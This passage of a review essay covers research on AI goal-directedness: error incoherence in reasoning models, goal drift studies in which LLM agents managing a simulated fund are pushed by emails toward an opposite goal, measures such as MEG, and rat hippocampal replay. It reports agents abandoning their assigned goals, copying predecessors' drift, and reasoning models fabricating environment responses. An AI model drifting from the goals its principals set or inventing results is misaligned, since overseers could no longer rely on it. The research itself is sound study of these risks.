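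The researchers also gave the models larger reasoning budgets, which let them think for longer. Accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Both findings can be true because length has a different cause in each. Under a fixed budget, an attempt may run long because the model has got stuck or switched approach, so length is partly a sign of difficulty. The first finding therefore doesn't show that making a model reason for longer makes it less consistent. A larger budget gives every attempt more room to correct mistakes. Hägele and colleagues think this is the likely reason larger budgets help, though they can't confirm it because companies don't publish how the budgets work.

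One of their experiments comes closer to a rollout. They trained small language models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The models saw only positions the program had reached during training, but in the test they had to continue from their own predictions. The models' errors became less consistent with each step, as expected if small mistakes build up. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

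The study also suggests a way simulation could help. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but left bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't undo an action and try again. But an agent with a world model can simulate an action many times before taking it. Averaging those rollouts should make its choices more consistent, though it would not remove an error that all the rollouts share.

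Critics have objected to using the measure to draw conclusions about goals. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, RobertM (2026) points out that a model can have tiny errors that are almost all variance. For example, if an agent fails a single test at random on 1 percent of its attempts, its error is 0.01 and its squared bias is 0.0001, so its error-incoherence is 0.99. An agent that fails half the time has an error-incoherence of only 0.5. The more reliable agent looks less coherent by this measure, even though it could pursue a goal, including a harmful one, far more steadily.

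One of the paper's researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. The researcher also argued that a model whose errors are mostly variance is less likely to pursue an unintended goal in the same way across attempts. That is reasonable for goals that show up as errors on the tasks tested. But those tasks had known right answers, and an agent with an unintended goal might have no reason to answer incorrectly.

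*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a simpler explanation for the difference between long and short attempts, which is that a long argument can make more of the answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them.

The evidence also has limited bearing on simulation, because written reasoning differs from a rollout in a world model. Qian and colleagues similarly distinguish foresight, which predicts how the environment will change, from making a plan to reach a goal. A model working through a chemistry question usually has no action to choose and no future state to predict, so its inconsistent answers show only that errors can build up over a long chain of thought.

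An agent can make inconsistent errors even when its goal hasn't changed. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* conjectures that many of these errors occur because information about the goal loses influence as the record of the task grows. It proposes testing this by repeating the relevant information just before the model decides. If the error disappears, the model had lost track of the goal rather than adopted another.

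### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. They told a language-model agent to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and then let it trade for many simulated quarters. The agent also received emails and news articles that encouraged it to pursue the opposite goal, but none contained an instruction to change goals.

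The main drift score measures how much less of its budget an agent invests in line with its goal when it is under such pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2. After 30 quarters under pressure, four models given only a plain statement of their goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A firmer instruction to pursue only that goal nearly eliminated the drift.

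Agents drifted again in another version, where they first had to pursue profit as a temporary step, notice when the fund had grown large enough, and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its new investments in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents more often drifted through inaction, by keeping the profitable stocks they should have sold.

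To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, which produced much less drift in most cases. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past replies with meaningless text. Drift increased with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

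Newer models drift much less under this pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a profit goal and a more explicit prompt. Over 30 quarters, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift.

The newer models did worse when they took over a task that had already gone wrong. Menon and colleagues gave each one the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and let it continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The models that reasoned before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. When the models took over after 32 quarters under a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new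 money accordingly, but didn't sell the investments they had inherited from GPT-4o-mini.

The effect depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in an emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first and pressure to put the sickest first. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. (Many people would prefer an agent that drifted from that goal.)

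These studies suggest that an agent's persistence depends heavily on what its record contains. An agent can keep its goal through a very long task but lose it when the record is full of someone else's mistakes. The record can also make an agent keep a goal it should drop. In another test, Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original instruction to ask for low emissions. Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal when it acted without reasoning first, but usually switched when it reasoned.

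This drift looks more like habit than too much planning. The agent continues what it, or its predecessor, was already doing, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever. A planner like PlaNet should be less prone to it, because at every step it scores new plans with a reward model that its past actions don't change. But neither study tested this, since neither gave its agents a world model or varied how much they simulated. Reasoning helped in some of Menon and colleagues' tests, which is some evidence against the idea that thinking ahead causes drift, but that reasoning may not have included any rollouts. To isolate simulation as a cause, researchers would have to give the same agent the same goal and record, and change only whether it runs rollouts before it acts.

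## What counts as being more goal-directed

An experiment that switches rollouts on and off also needs a measure of goal-directedness, and researchers disagree about what to measure. Some define goal-directedness by what an agent does, and others by the process that produces its behaviour. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) takes the second approach. It treats goal-directed behaviour as behaviour driven by considering what actions might lead to, and describes a controller that predicts those outcomes with a world model. Under this definition, rollouts automatically make an agent goal-directed, so an experiment can't test whether they do.

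Other process-based definitions don't require simulation. Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, define a goal as an internal state that forms before the action, allows different ways of carrying it out, and lasts while the agent carries it out. They looked for such states in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a language model that writes code, as it worked through lists of subtasks such as checking for palindromes. In these tests, 122 of the model's attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) encoded the next subtask. Three tokens before the model started a subtask, a readout from these heads described it correctly about 90 percent of the time. Copying the heads' output into a program in another language made the model carry out the same operation there up to 96 percent of the time.

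The model did all this without rollouts. It apparently doesn't carry the goal forward from word to word, but keeps rereading the task in its instructions and comparing it with the code so far. Sharma and colleagues add that models of this size don't reliably overcome unexpected obstacles. A model can therefore have a goal in their sense and still not be persistent.

Process-based definitions differ on which process counts. A behavioural definition doesn't specify a process, so researchers can use it to test whether rollouts make agents more goal-directed. There are two formal behavioural measures.

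### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming every action is equally likely.

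The calculation starts from a utility function, which gives a score to each outcome. An agent might pursue that utility well or badly, so the method considers every level of success. For each level, it takes the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible (the "maximum entropy" in the name). It then keeps whichever of these policies best predicts the real agent:

MEG = max over q of the average of Σ [ log q(action | situation) − log(1/n) ].

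Here q is one of those policies and n is the number of available actions. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and the average is over what the agent actually does.

Suppose an agent makes one choice between two actions and picks the better one 90 percent of the time. The policy that predicts it best also gives the better action a probability of 0.9. Using natural logarithms, its average score is

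0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.325.

A uniform guess scores log 0.5 = −0.693, so MEG is −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368. If the agent picks the better action 50 percent of the time, no policy in the set predicts it better than a uniform guess, and MEG is 0. If it always picks the better action, MEG is 0.693, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The maximum for ten such choices in a row is 6.93, so it makes little sense to compare scores from tasks of different sizes.

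An agent that picks the better action only 10 percent of the time also scores 0.368, because choosing the worse action that reliably is as unlikely to be an accident as choosing the better one equally often. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple alternative of negating the score of any agent that does worse than random.

The score also depends heavily on the assumed utility function. Suppose the larger reward in the corridor moves between the two ends at random, a sign at the fork shows where it is, and an agent always turns left. Its MEG is 0 if we assume it wants the larger reward, because it chooses correctly only half the time, but 0.693 if we assume it wants to be at the left end.

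When an agent's goal is unknown, the method can score the agent against each utility function in a class and take the highest score. The class has to be limited, because any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions. This is Shah's objection to the coherence theorems in another form. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring goal-directedness only towards states of the world.

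A low MEG score can also mean that the goal was easy. MacDermott and colleagues tested an optimal agent in a small grid world with a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the agent's MEG relative to the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when the goal is large, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

### Failing to try and being unable

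MEG falls when an agent makes mistakes, whether it lacks the ability to do better or doesn't use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues separate the two by comparing an agent with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (attainable result − random result).

A score of 1 means that the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

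For example, an agent might have to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, whose heights are drawn uniformly at random between 5 and 10 centimetres. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose two agents have the same raw task score, an average of 16.5. The first measures blocks so poorly that 16.5 is the best it can do, so its GD is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1. The second can measure accurately enough to reach 17.5 but doesn't, so its GD is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6.

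Everitt and colleagues used this tower problem as one of four tasks in a simulated world of blocks. The agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy, with a typical error of 10 percent. The other tasks are:

- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: also build those towers, while the environment replaces a fifth of the agent's actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia.
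- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

To measure each model's capabilities, the researchers tested the necessary skills separately. For instance, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would have built if it had estimated every block in the larger task as accurately.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo), two from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). All eight are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

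No model was fully goal-directed on the tower task or the combined task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. The length of the larger tasks did not explain the drop.

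The results also show that a more capable model isn't always more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to order, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on the combined task, but scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as expected from their separate skills. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

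The method has weaknesses. If a model is also careless in the separate skill tests, its attainable result comes out too low and its GD too high. GD also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that stops measuring may be pursuing another goal learned in training, such as keeping its answers short. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. Results for those models would be the most useful here because they think the most before they act.

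A planning agent's rollouts might count as one of its abilities. If they improve the separate skills as much as the whole task, the top and bottom of the fraction rise by the same proportion, so the agent builds taller towers but its GD stays the same.

### Whether anyone can measure it objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of this kind describes a property of the agent itself. Their main objection to behavioural tests is that the same behaviour fits many goals. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not want the cheese tomorrow. Anyone calculating a score first has to choose one of these descriptions, and the mouse's behaviour so far doesn't settle which is right. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, the calculation quickly becomes impractical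 because each mouse's best move depends on the other's.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent doesn't solve the problem. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a language model's internal activity. They treated models whose training scored only a few tokens as more goal-directed than models whose training scored every token. The classifier could still tell the two kinds apart on a new set of mathematics problems. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so what a classifier learns from one may not apply to another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent, as with a mouse that looks for something yellow and so finds cheese.

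They support this with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then used a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that goals can't be read from a network's activity, because weights can be hard to read even when activity isn't. In the Sokoban agent and in the coding model that Sharma and colleagues studied, researchers found the agent's next steps in its activity and changed what it did by editing that activity.

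The argument about descriptions is stronger and has a long history. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) concluded that goals exist only once an observer chooses variables that bring them out. The best reply is to accept this and compare agents relative to choices made in advance. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, which specifies where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as causing an action, what counts as a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Speed also depends on a frame, but two people who agree to measure it relative to the road can find out which of two cars is faster. Similarly, researchers who first fix a goal and a set of situations can find out which of two agents is more goal-directed relative to them. Rajcic and Søgaard accept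 that the measures can be useful if their users state the assumptions and stay within them.

The choice of agent boundary matters especially for rollouts. If the world model is part of the agent, a rollout is part of its thinking. If the model is an outside tool, as in Qian and colleagues' experiment, each simulation is an action that uses up a turn, so an agent that simulates a lot may seem slow to pursue its goal. Even when researchers agree on a frame, another frame might give a different answer. The agent that always turns left scores higher than one that follows the sign if the declared goal is the left end, but lower if the goal is the larger reward. A result is more convincing if it holds under several reasonable frames.

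Researchers can also combine the two kinds of test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes and used probes to decode its internal map of each maze. On average, 58 percent of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been correct. This suggests that many of its failures came from an inaccurate map rather than weak goal-directedness. But an inaccurate map will also match some wrong moves by chance, and the model's moves overall fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one.

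### When two agents behave alike

The formula for MEG includes situations, actions and utilities, but not how the agent chose. An agent that simulates and one that doesn't will therefore get the same score if they do the same things. They will also get the same GD score if they do equally well on the separate skills too. If the two would behave alike in every possible situation, rollouts make no difference to goal-directedness as behaviour, though they might help someone read the agent's plans.

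Two agents that have behaved alike so far may behave differently later. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. They describe two world models that both fit everything observed so far. Suppose that the patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model, the first treatment now works for 20 percent of patients and the second for 80 percent, while under the other model the first works for 80 percent and the second for 40 percent. An agent with the first model would choose the second treatment and an agent with the other model would choose the first, and nobody could have predicted this difference from their earlier behaviour.

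Bellot and colleagues also proved when an observer can use an agent's past behaviour to rule out a choice, assuming the agent has a world model and picks what it expects to work best. Ruling out a choice is easier if the new condition was already common in the old data, or if the observer has seen the agent in several different environments. If the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

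In the fork example, all three agents turn left before the left reward drops, and each has a MEG of 0.693 for the goal of collecting the larger reward. After the drop, the planner with the up-to-date reward model turns right and still scores 0.693. The model-free agent and the planner with the outdated reward model still turn left, so both score −0.693, with the minus sign showing that they do worse than random. The minus sign is useful here because without it all three agents would still score 0.693. Rollouts can therefore affect a behavioural measure only by changing what the agent does in new situations, and a test limited to familiar situations will miss any effect.

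### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have applied either measure to the same agent with and without rollouts. The closest studies compare task scores, which could improve entirely through greater skill. Hamrick and colleagues compared MuZero's scores with and without search. *MA-WAM* (2026), on teams of agents that plan with a shared world model, has tighter controls in one respect, because its planning and reactive versions act through the same interface and so have comparable information. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports that a robot succeeded about 15 percent more often when it imagined the results of four candidate movements before choosing one.

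Task scores can also conflict with measures of goal-directedness. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 called outside tools about 30 times per task without a world model and one to eight times with a world model. The study's execution score rewards fewer calls. Everitt and colleagues, however, treated extra measurements by a model as a sign that it was trying harder, so by their standard the drop in calls might count as less effort.

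A decisive experiment would need the same task, the same training data and the same skill, with only the rollouts changed. It could go as follows:

1. Train one agent that has both a policy and a world model, then freeze its weights. One version runs rollouts before acting, and the other acts from the policy alone.
2. Choose familiar tasks on which the two versions do equally well. Otherwise a later difference might only reflect skill.
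3. Give both versions the same news about any change and the same amount of computation. The version without rollouts could spend its share on a placebo, such as rollouts that attach each predicted outcome to the wrong action.
4. Change what an outcome is worth (a revaluation test), block the usual route, or move the agent somewhere unfamiliar, and repeat each test many times.
5. Score both versions against a goal declared in advance, and check whether the result holds for other reasonable goals.

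It would also help to compare the planner with a policy that ignores the goal. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), the planner solved 24 percent of the medium-difficulty tasks in a simulated pushing game, but a policy that always moved in one well-chosen direction solved 20 percent. The planner solved fewer of the hard tasks, 16 percent, but that result is better evidence of goal-directedness because a policy that ignored the goal solved none.

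Switching off the rollouts may not stop the agent from planning, since the policy network may plan internally, as the Sokoban agent does. If the version without rollouts does better when it has extra time before its first move, as that agent did, the experiment is probably comparing two kinds of planning. The experiment also does not test the effect of background planning, because both versions may have learned from rollouts during training. Testing that would require a second agent trained without rollouts.

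If simulation makes agents goal-directed, versions of an agent with and without rollouts should score the same on familiar tasks, but the version with rollouts should do better as soon as something changes. If training alone is enough, the version without rollouts should do just as well, at least when its training was varied. If simulation makes behaviour less coherent, the version with rollouts should be harder to predict from any single goal, especially on long tasks where its world model makes more mistakes.

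## Whether replay and prospection guide choice in animals and people

Researchers can record what look like imagined routes in an animal's brain activity shortly before it chooses, and check whether its choice is related to them. They can't switch off only a rat's imagination while holding what it has learned fixed.

Researchers read such a route by placing fine electrodes near dozens or hundreds of place cells in a rat's hippocampus and recording where the rat is in the maze when each cell fires. When the cells later fire in sequence, the researchers infer the places from the cells. They find two main kinds of sequence. Replay happens mostly during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of electrical activity at 150 to 250 cycles per second. Theta sweeps happen mostly while the animal moves, and follow a slower rhythm called theta, at 6 to 12 cycles per second. In each cycle, activity usually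 passes from cells for places at or just behind the animal to cells for places ahead of it.

Both kinds of sequence resemble rollouts, but we can't infer from this what they are for. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, lists three possibilities for replay: it may store memories, retrieve them to guide future behaviour, or just reflect how the cells are already connected.

### Replays that run to the goal

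The best-known evidence for planning comes from an experiment that Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster published in 2013. Four rats searched for rewards in an open arena with small wells. On every second trial, the reward was in a well called home, which stayed the same all day. On the other trials, it was in a randomly chosen well. No random well came up twice in the first 19 trials of a day, so each trip home began at a new place and led to a known goal. Before the rat set off, its replays tended to run from where it was to the home well, and they predicted the path it then took. These replays couldn't simply repeat an earlier trip, because the rat had never made that trip.

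Other researchers have linked replay to choices further ahead, using a memory task in which rats needed information from one action several actions later. Replays of distant places matched choices that the rats made only after completing another task. This happened only when replay could reduce the load on the rats' memory, which suggests that the replays were useful.

But the home-bound replays could have another explanation. Replays tend to start at the animal's current position, and the home well was the only place that had repeatedly given a reward. If the brain favours places that have often been rewarding, many replays will run from the rat to the home well, whether or not the rat uses them to choose. To separate these explanations, researchers need a task in which the animal's next choice often differs from the place that has been most rewarding.

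### A task that separates the next choice from past rewards

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, built such a task. Four rats worked in a maze with eight arms, only one of which held a large reward at any time. On each trial, a rat collected a little food at a home port, held its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, and then picked an arm. The reward stayed in the same arm until the rat collected it between 4 and 15 times, and then moved without warning. The rat therefore alternated between searching for the right arm and returning to it.

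The delay before each choice gave the rats plenty of time to plan. Roughly 35 to 47 percent of their ripples, depending on the rat, represented a part of the maze they weren't in. The researchers compared how often these remote replays showed the arm the rat was about to choose, the arm it had just visited, and the arm that had held the reward before the last move. By chance, each arm would appear in 12.5 percent of remote replays.

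During searches, about 20 percent of the remote replays before a choice showed the previous goal arm, which no longer held a reward. The arm the rat was about to choose appeared slightly more often than chance in two rats but not in the other two. The arm it had just visited appeared less often than chance. The results were much the same once the rat had found the reward and was returning to it every time, when it was more likely to have a plan to replay.

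Replay didn't explain the rats' mistakes either. If they chose by simulating the correct arm, they should have replayed it less before errors. Three rats showed no consistent difference in replay of the current goal before correct and incorrect choices, and the fourth replayed it more before errors. A statistical model that used replay counts to distinguish correct trials from errors did little better than guessing. Replaying the old goal didn't work as a warning to stay away either, since it was equally likely before visits to that arm and visits to other arms.

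The rats stopped favouring an old goal within a few trials of the reward moving, but they kept replaying it through at least two more changes of goal. They also replayed arms more if they hadn't visited them recently. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay maintains memories of places that have been valuable or are at risk of being forgotten. They think this may also explain the earlier findings, because the rats replayed the current goal more as they collected more rewards there, although the correlation was weak.

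The experiment is strong because the pattern held in individual rats and persisted when the researchers looked only at the last replay before each choice, or only at replays running outwards along an arm. Its main limitation is that the rats knew the maze very well. Once a rat remembers which arm holds the reward, it has no route to work out. Simulating routes would have been more useful in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, where every trip home was new.

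Other results count against a direct role for replay in choice. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, rats chose between arms, some of which gave them a shock, and their replays showed no bias towards safe or shock arms. Most replays occurred at the main reward site between trials. On two trials where it had no choice to make, one rat replayed a shock arm and then a safe arm just before entering an arm, which would otherwise look like deliberation. NeuroBriefs' *Planning in the Brain* (2026) reports that a 2025 review by van der Meer and Bendor found surprisingly little evidence that awake replay directly steers rodents' choices.

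### Theta sweeps that point to the goal

Theta sweeps may be better candidates for guiding choice. Rats usually run towards what they want, which makes it hard to tell whether a sweep points to the goal or to where the rat is heading. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, avoided this problem by analysing recordings from the Honeycomb maze, where rats reach an unmarked goal by stepping from one raised platform to another. A rat waits on its platform for about ten seconds, often turning round, until two neighbouring platforms rise and it has to choose one. Often neither platform lies directly towards the goal.

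The researchers identified 137,651 sweeps in five rats. The sweeps pointed towards the goal much more consistently than in the direction the rat was moving or facing, and when a rat moved away from the goal, the sweeps tended to run backwards. After the goal moved, they pointed more towards the new goal than the old one. By contrast, the replays in Gillespie's rats kept representing old goals long after the rats had stopped visiting them.

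In the last five seconds of each wait, the sweeps pointed more consistently towards the goal before correct choices than before incorrect ones, even after the researchers allowed for distance from the goal. The evidence for this difference is modest (five rats, p = 0.03 on a one-sided test).

Yu and colleagues found the same goal bias when they reanalysed recordings from Pfeiffer and Foster's four rats. The bias was about twice as strong when the rats were heading home as when they were looking for a random reward.

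Yu and colleagues interpret the sweeps as a basis for planning, but the sweeps seem to indicate the direction of the goal rather than compare possible actions. They occurred before the rat could see which platforms it would have to choose between, and their direction didn't predict which way it would move. A rat that knows the direction of the goal can pick the better platform without imagining what would happen on either one. The researchers also reproduced the sweeps in a simulated network, but only by giving it an input that already pointed to the goal. Another part of the brain may therefore work out where the goal is, and the sweeps may pass this information on or merely reflect it.

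Sweep-like sequences can also occur in animals that are standing still. *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations* reports that these sequences preferentially represented a rat's next choice in a memory task. Ripples sometimes represented future locations too, but they were rare and tended to represent places the rat visited often. Perhaps the brain uses theta sequences for the choice at hand and replay mainly for memory, but the evidence for this division is so far only correlational.

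### Interrupting ripples

Researchers have to interfere with replay to find out whether it causes anything. In 2012, Jadhav and colleagues detected ripples in awake rats as they began and cut them short with a small electrical pulse. The rats got worse at choosing a maze arm when the right choice depended on where they had just been, but could still make the simpler return trip. In 2019, Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues used light to make ripples last longer, and the rats' memory in a maze improved.

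These experiments show that ripples matter for behaviour that depends on memory, but not that rats use them to plan. The interventions changed whether replay occurred or how long it lasted, but not which places it represented. A rat that can't replay may fail because it can't simulate its options, or because it has lost track of where it has been. A more decisive experiment would interrupt only the replays of one arm of the maze and check whether the rat's next choice changed.

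### Replay as learning

If replay improves behaviour without determining the next choice, it may work like background planning. The most developed theory of this kind is one that Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw published in 2018. As *Exploring replay* (2025) explains, it combines Dyna with prioritised sweeping, an older method that responds to a surprise by first updating the places that lead to it. In this theory, each replayed step is a backup like Dyna's. A brain has time for only some of these backups, so it should start with the ones that will add the most to future reward:

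priority = gain × need.

Gain is the extra reward the animal will collect on each visit to a place because the backup changes what it does there. Need is how many times it can expect to visit that place, with later visits discounted.

Suppose the left reward has dropped from 4 to 1, and earlier backups have lowered the value of the first position in the left arm to 0.9. One more backup, at the fork, would lower the value of turning left from 3.24 to 0.81. The agent would then turn right, which is worth 1.62, so the gain is 1.62 − 0.81 = 0.81. If the agent is at the fork now, the need is 1, counting only this visit, and the priority is 0.81. If it won't be back for ten moves, the need is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and the priority is about 0.28. If the left reward had instead risen from 4 to 5, the gain would be zero, since the agent was going to turn left anyway.

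Mattar and Daw's theory explains why replay runs in different directions at different times. When an animal finds an unexpected reward, the most useful updates are to its value estimates for the places it has just passed through, so replay runs backwards along the route. Before the animal sets off, the places ahead are the ones it is most likely to visit soon, so replay runs forwards. Rats on a straight track show both patterns. In their simulations, agents that replayed in order of priority learned a maze faster than agents that replayed at random.

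In this theory, forward replay before a choice and replay during rest are the same operation at different times. Either can make behaviour more goal-directed, but replay during rest may affect a choice the animal makes much later. A lack of correlation between replay and the next choice therefore does not refute the theory.

To rank a backup by its gain, as Mattar and Daw's theory requires, the brain would also need to know the backup's result before calculating it. Mattar and Daw present the theory as an account of which memories would be best to replay, not of how the brain finds them. The simpler model in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023) chooses which experiences to replay partly by how strongly the animal remembers them and how similar they are to each other. It comes close to Mattar and Daw's results without calculating hypothetical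 updates.

The replay of old goals in Gillespie's maze is also hard for the theory to explain. The surprise of finding an arm empty should trigger some replay of it, but a few backups should be enough to correct its value, after which more replay would bring little benefit. Yet the replays continued through several further changes of goal. A defender could reply that the arm might hold the reward again and that stored values fade unless refreshed, but then replay would serve much the same function as the memory maintenance that Gillespie and colleagues describe.

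Replay may also improve the brain's map of the environment. Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, suggest that when an animal discovers a wall or a reward, replay adds this information to the brain's representations of other places, so the animal already knows which way to go when it next reaches one of them. In their simulations, an agent that represented its position relative to walls and rewards could navigate a new environment without relearning, while an agent that represented only its absolute position could not. In recordings from rats, they found that place cells gained new firing locations after replays of those locations. When a landmark moved, new firing appeared at the same distance and direction from its new position as from its old one. If the brain works this way, an animal could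 respond flexibly without running a rollout at the moment of choice.

Mattar and Daw have since broadened their argument in a 2026 review, *Planning in the Brain*. According to the abstract on Unbound Medicine, neuroscientists have long compared planning to search algorithms that simulate actions to make an immediate choice. Mattar and Daw propose a wider definition that includes any mental simulation that supports learning, often well before a decision, which makes search before a choice a special case. According to Omnicuris' *The Neuroscience of Planning*, the review argues that replay trains other brain circuits, that grid cells (neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations) help the brain plan without searching step by step, and that the prefrontal cortex learns how to plan for different kinds of task.

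### A network that decides when to think

Mattar also helped develop a model in which rollouts do affect the next choice. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) first asked 94 people to find a hidden reward in a maze of 4 × 4 squares, where anyone who left at one edge reappeared at the opposite one. After finding it, participants were moved to a random square and had to get back to the reward, as many times as possible in 20 seconds. The walls and the reward's location then changed for the next round.

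People thought for longer when they were far from the reward, and before the first move from a new square. The researchers estimated thinking time by subtracting the time each person needed simply to see and respond, which they measured in rounds where the best path was marked.

They then trained a small neural network on the same task. At each step it could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of its 20 seconds, or run a rollout of up to eight imagined moves, which took 120 milliseconds. A rollout therefore saved time if it shortened the route by more than 0.3 moves on average. The network had to learn when to run one. After 8 million training rounds, it chose a rollout about 30 percent of the time, mostly in the situations where people also paused.

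There was a real but weak correlation between a person's thinking time and the network's probability of running a rollout. It averaged 0.19, and fell to 0.07 after the researchers accounted for distance from the reward. Distance alone had a correlation of 0.27 with thinking time, so a simple rule that people think longer when they are further from the reward predicted thinking time better than the network did.

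The evidence for how rollouts affected the network itself is much stronger, because the researchers could control the rollouts. They froze the network's weights, waited until it had found the reward in a new maze, and made it run a set number of rollouts before its next move. More rollouts, up to at least 15, led to shorter routes back to the reward. Most of this benefit disappeared when the researchers stopped the results of the rollouts from reaching the network, so extra computing time wasn't the main cause. The network also became more likely to take the first step of an imagined route if that route reached the goal, and less likely if it didn't.

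The network also collected less reward when the researchers blocked all rollouts. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of simulation, because training with rollouts available put less pressure on the network to learn to do without them. But the experiments do show that rollouts can immediately redirect an agent in a maze it has never seen, without changing its weights.

Jensen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in rats. They reanalysed 37 recording sessions in which rats returned repeatedly to a home location while the walls changed from one session to the next. The rats' replays passed through walls less often than chance would predict and reached the goal more often. A replay's first step was more likely to match the rat's next move when the replay reached the goal. There was no clear effect on trips to unknown locations, where the rat could not have known which replays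 were successful.

However, a rat that already knows the way might replay the right route and take it without the replay causing the choice. To address this, Jensen and colleagues looked at series of at least three replays while a rat stood still. If each replay improves the rat's plan, later replays should reach the goal more often, and they did. The third replay clearly reached the goal more often than the first (p = 0.009), but the difference between the second and the first was uncertain (p = 0.068). The rats might also have stopped replaying once they had found a good route, which could produce a similar pattern. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test whether replay causes choices in animals.

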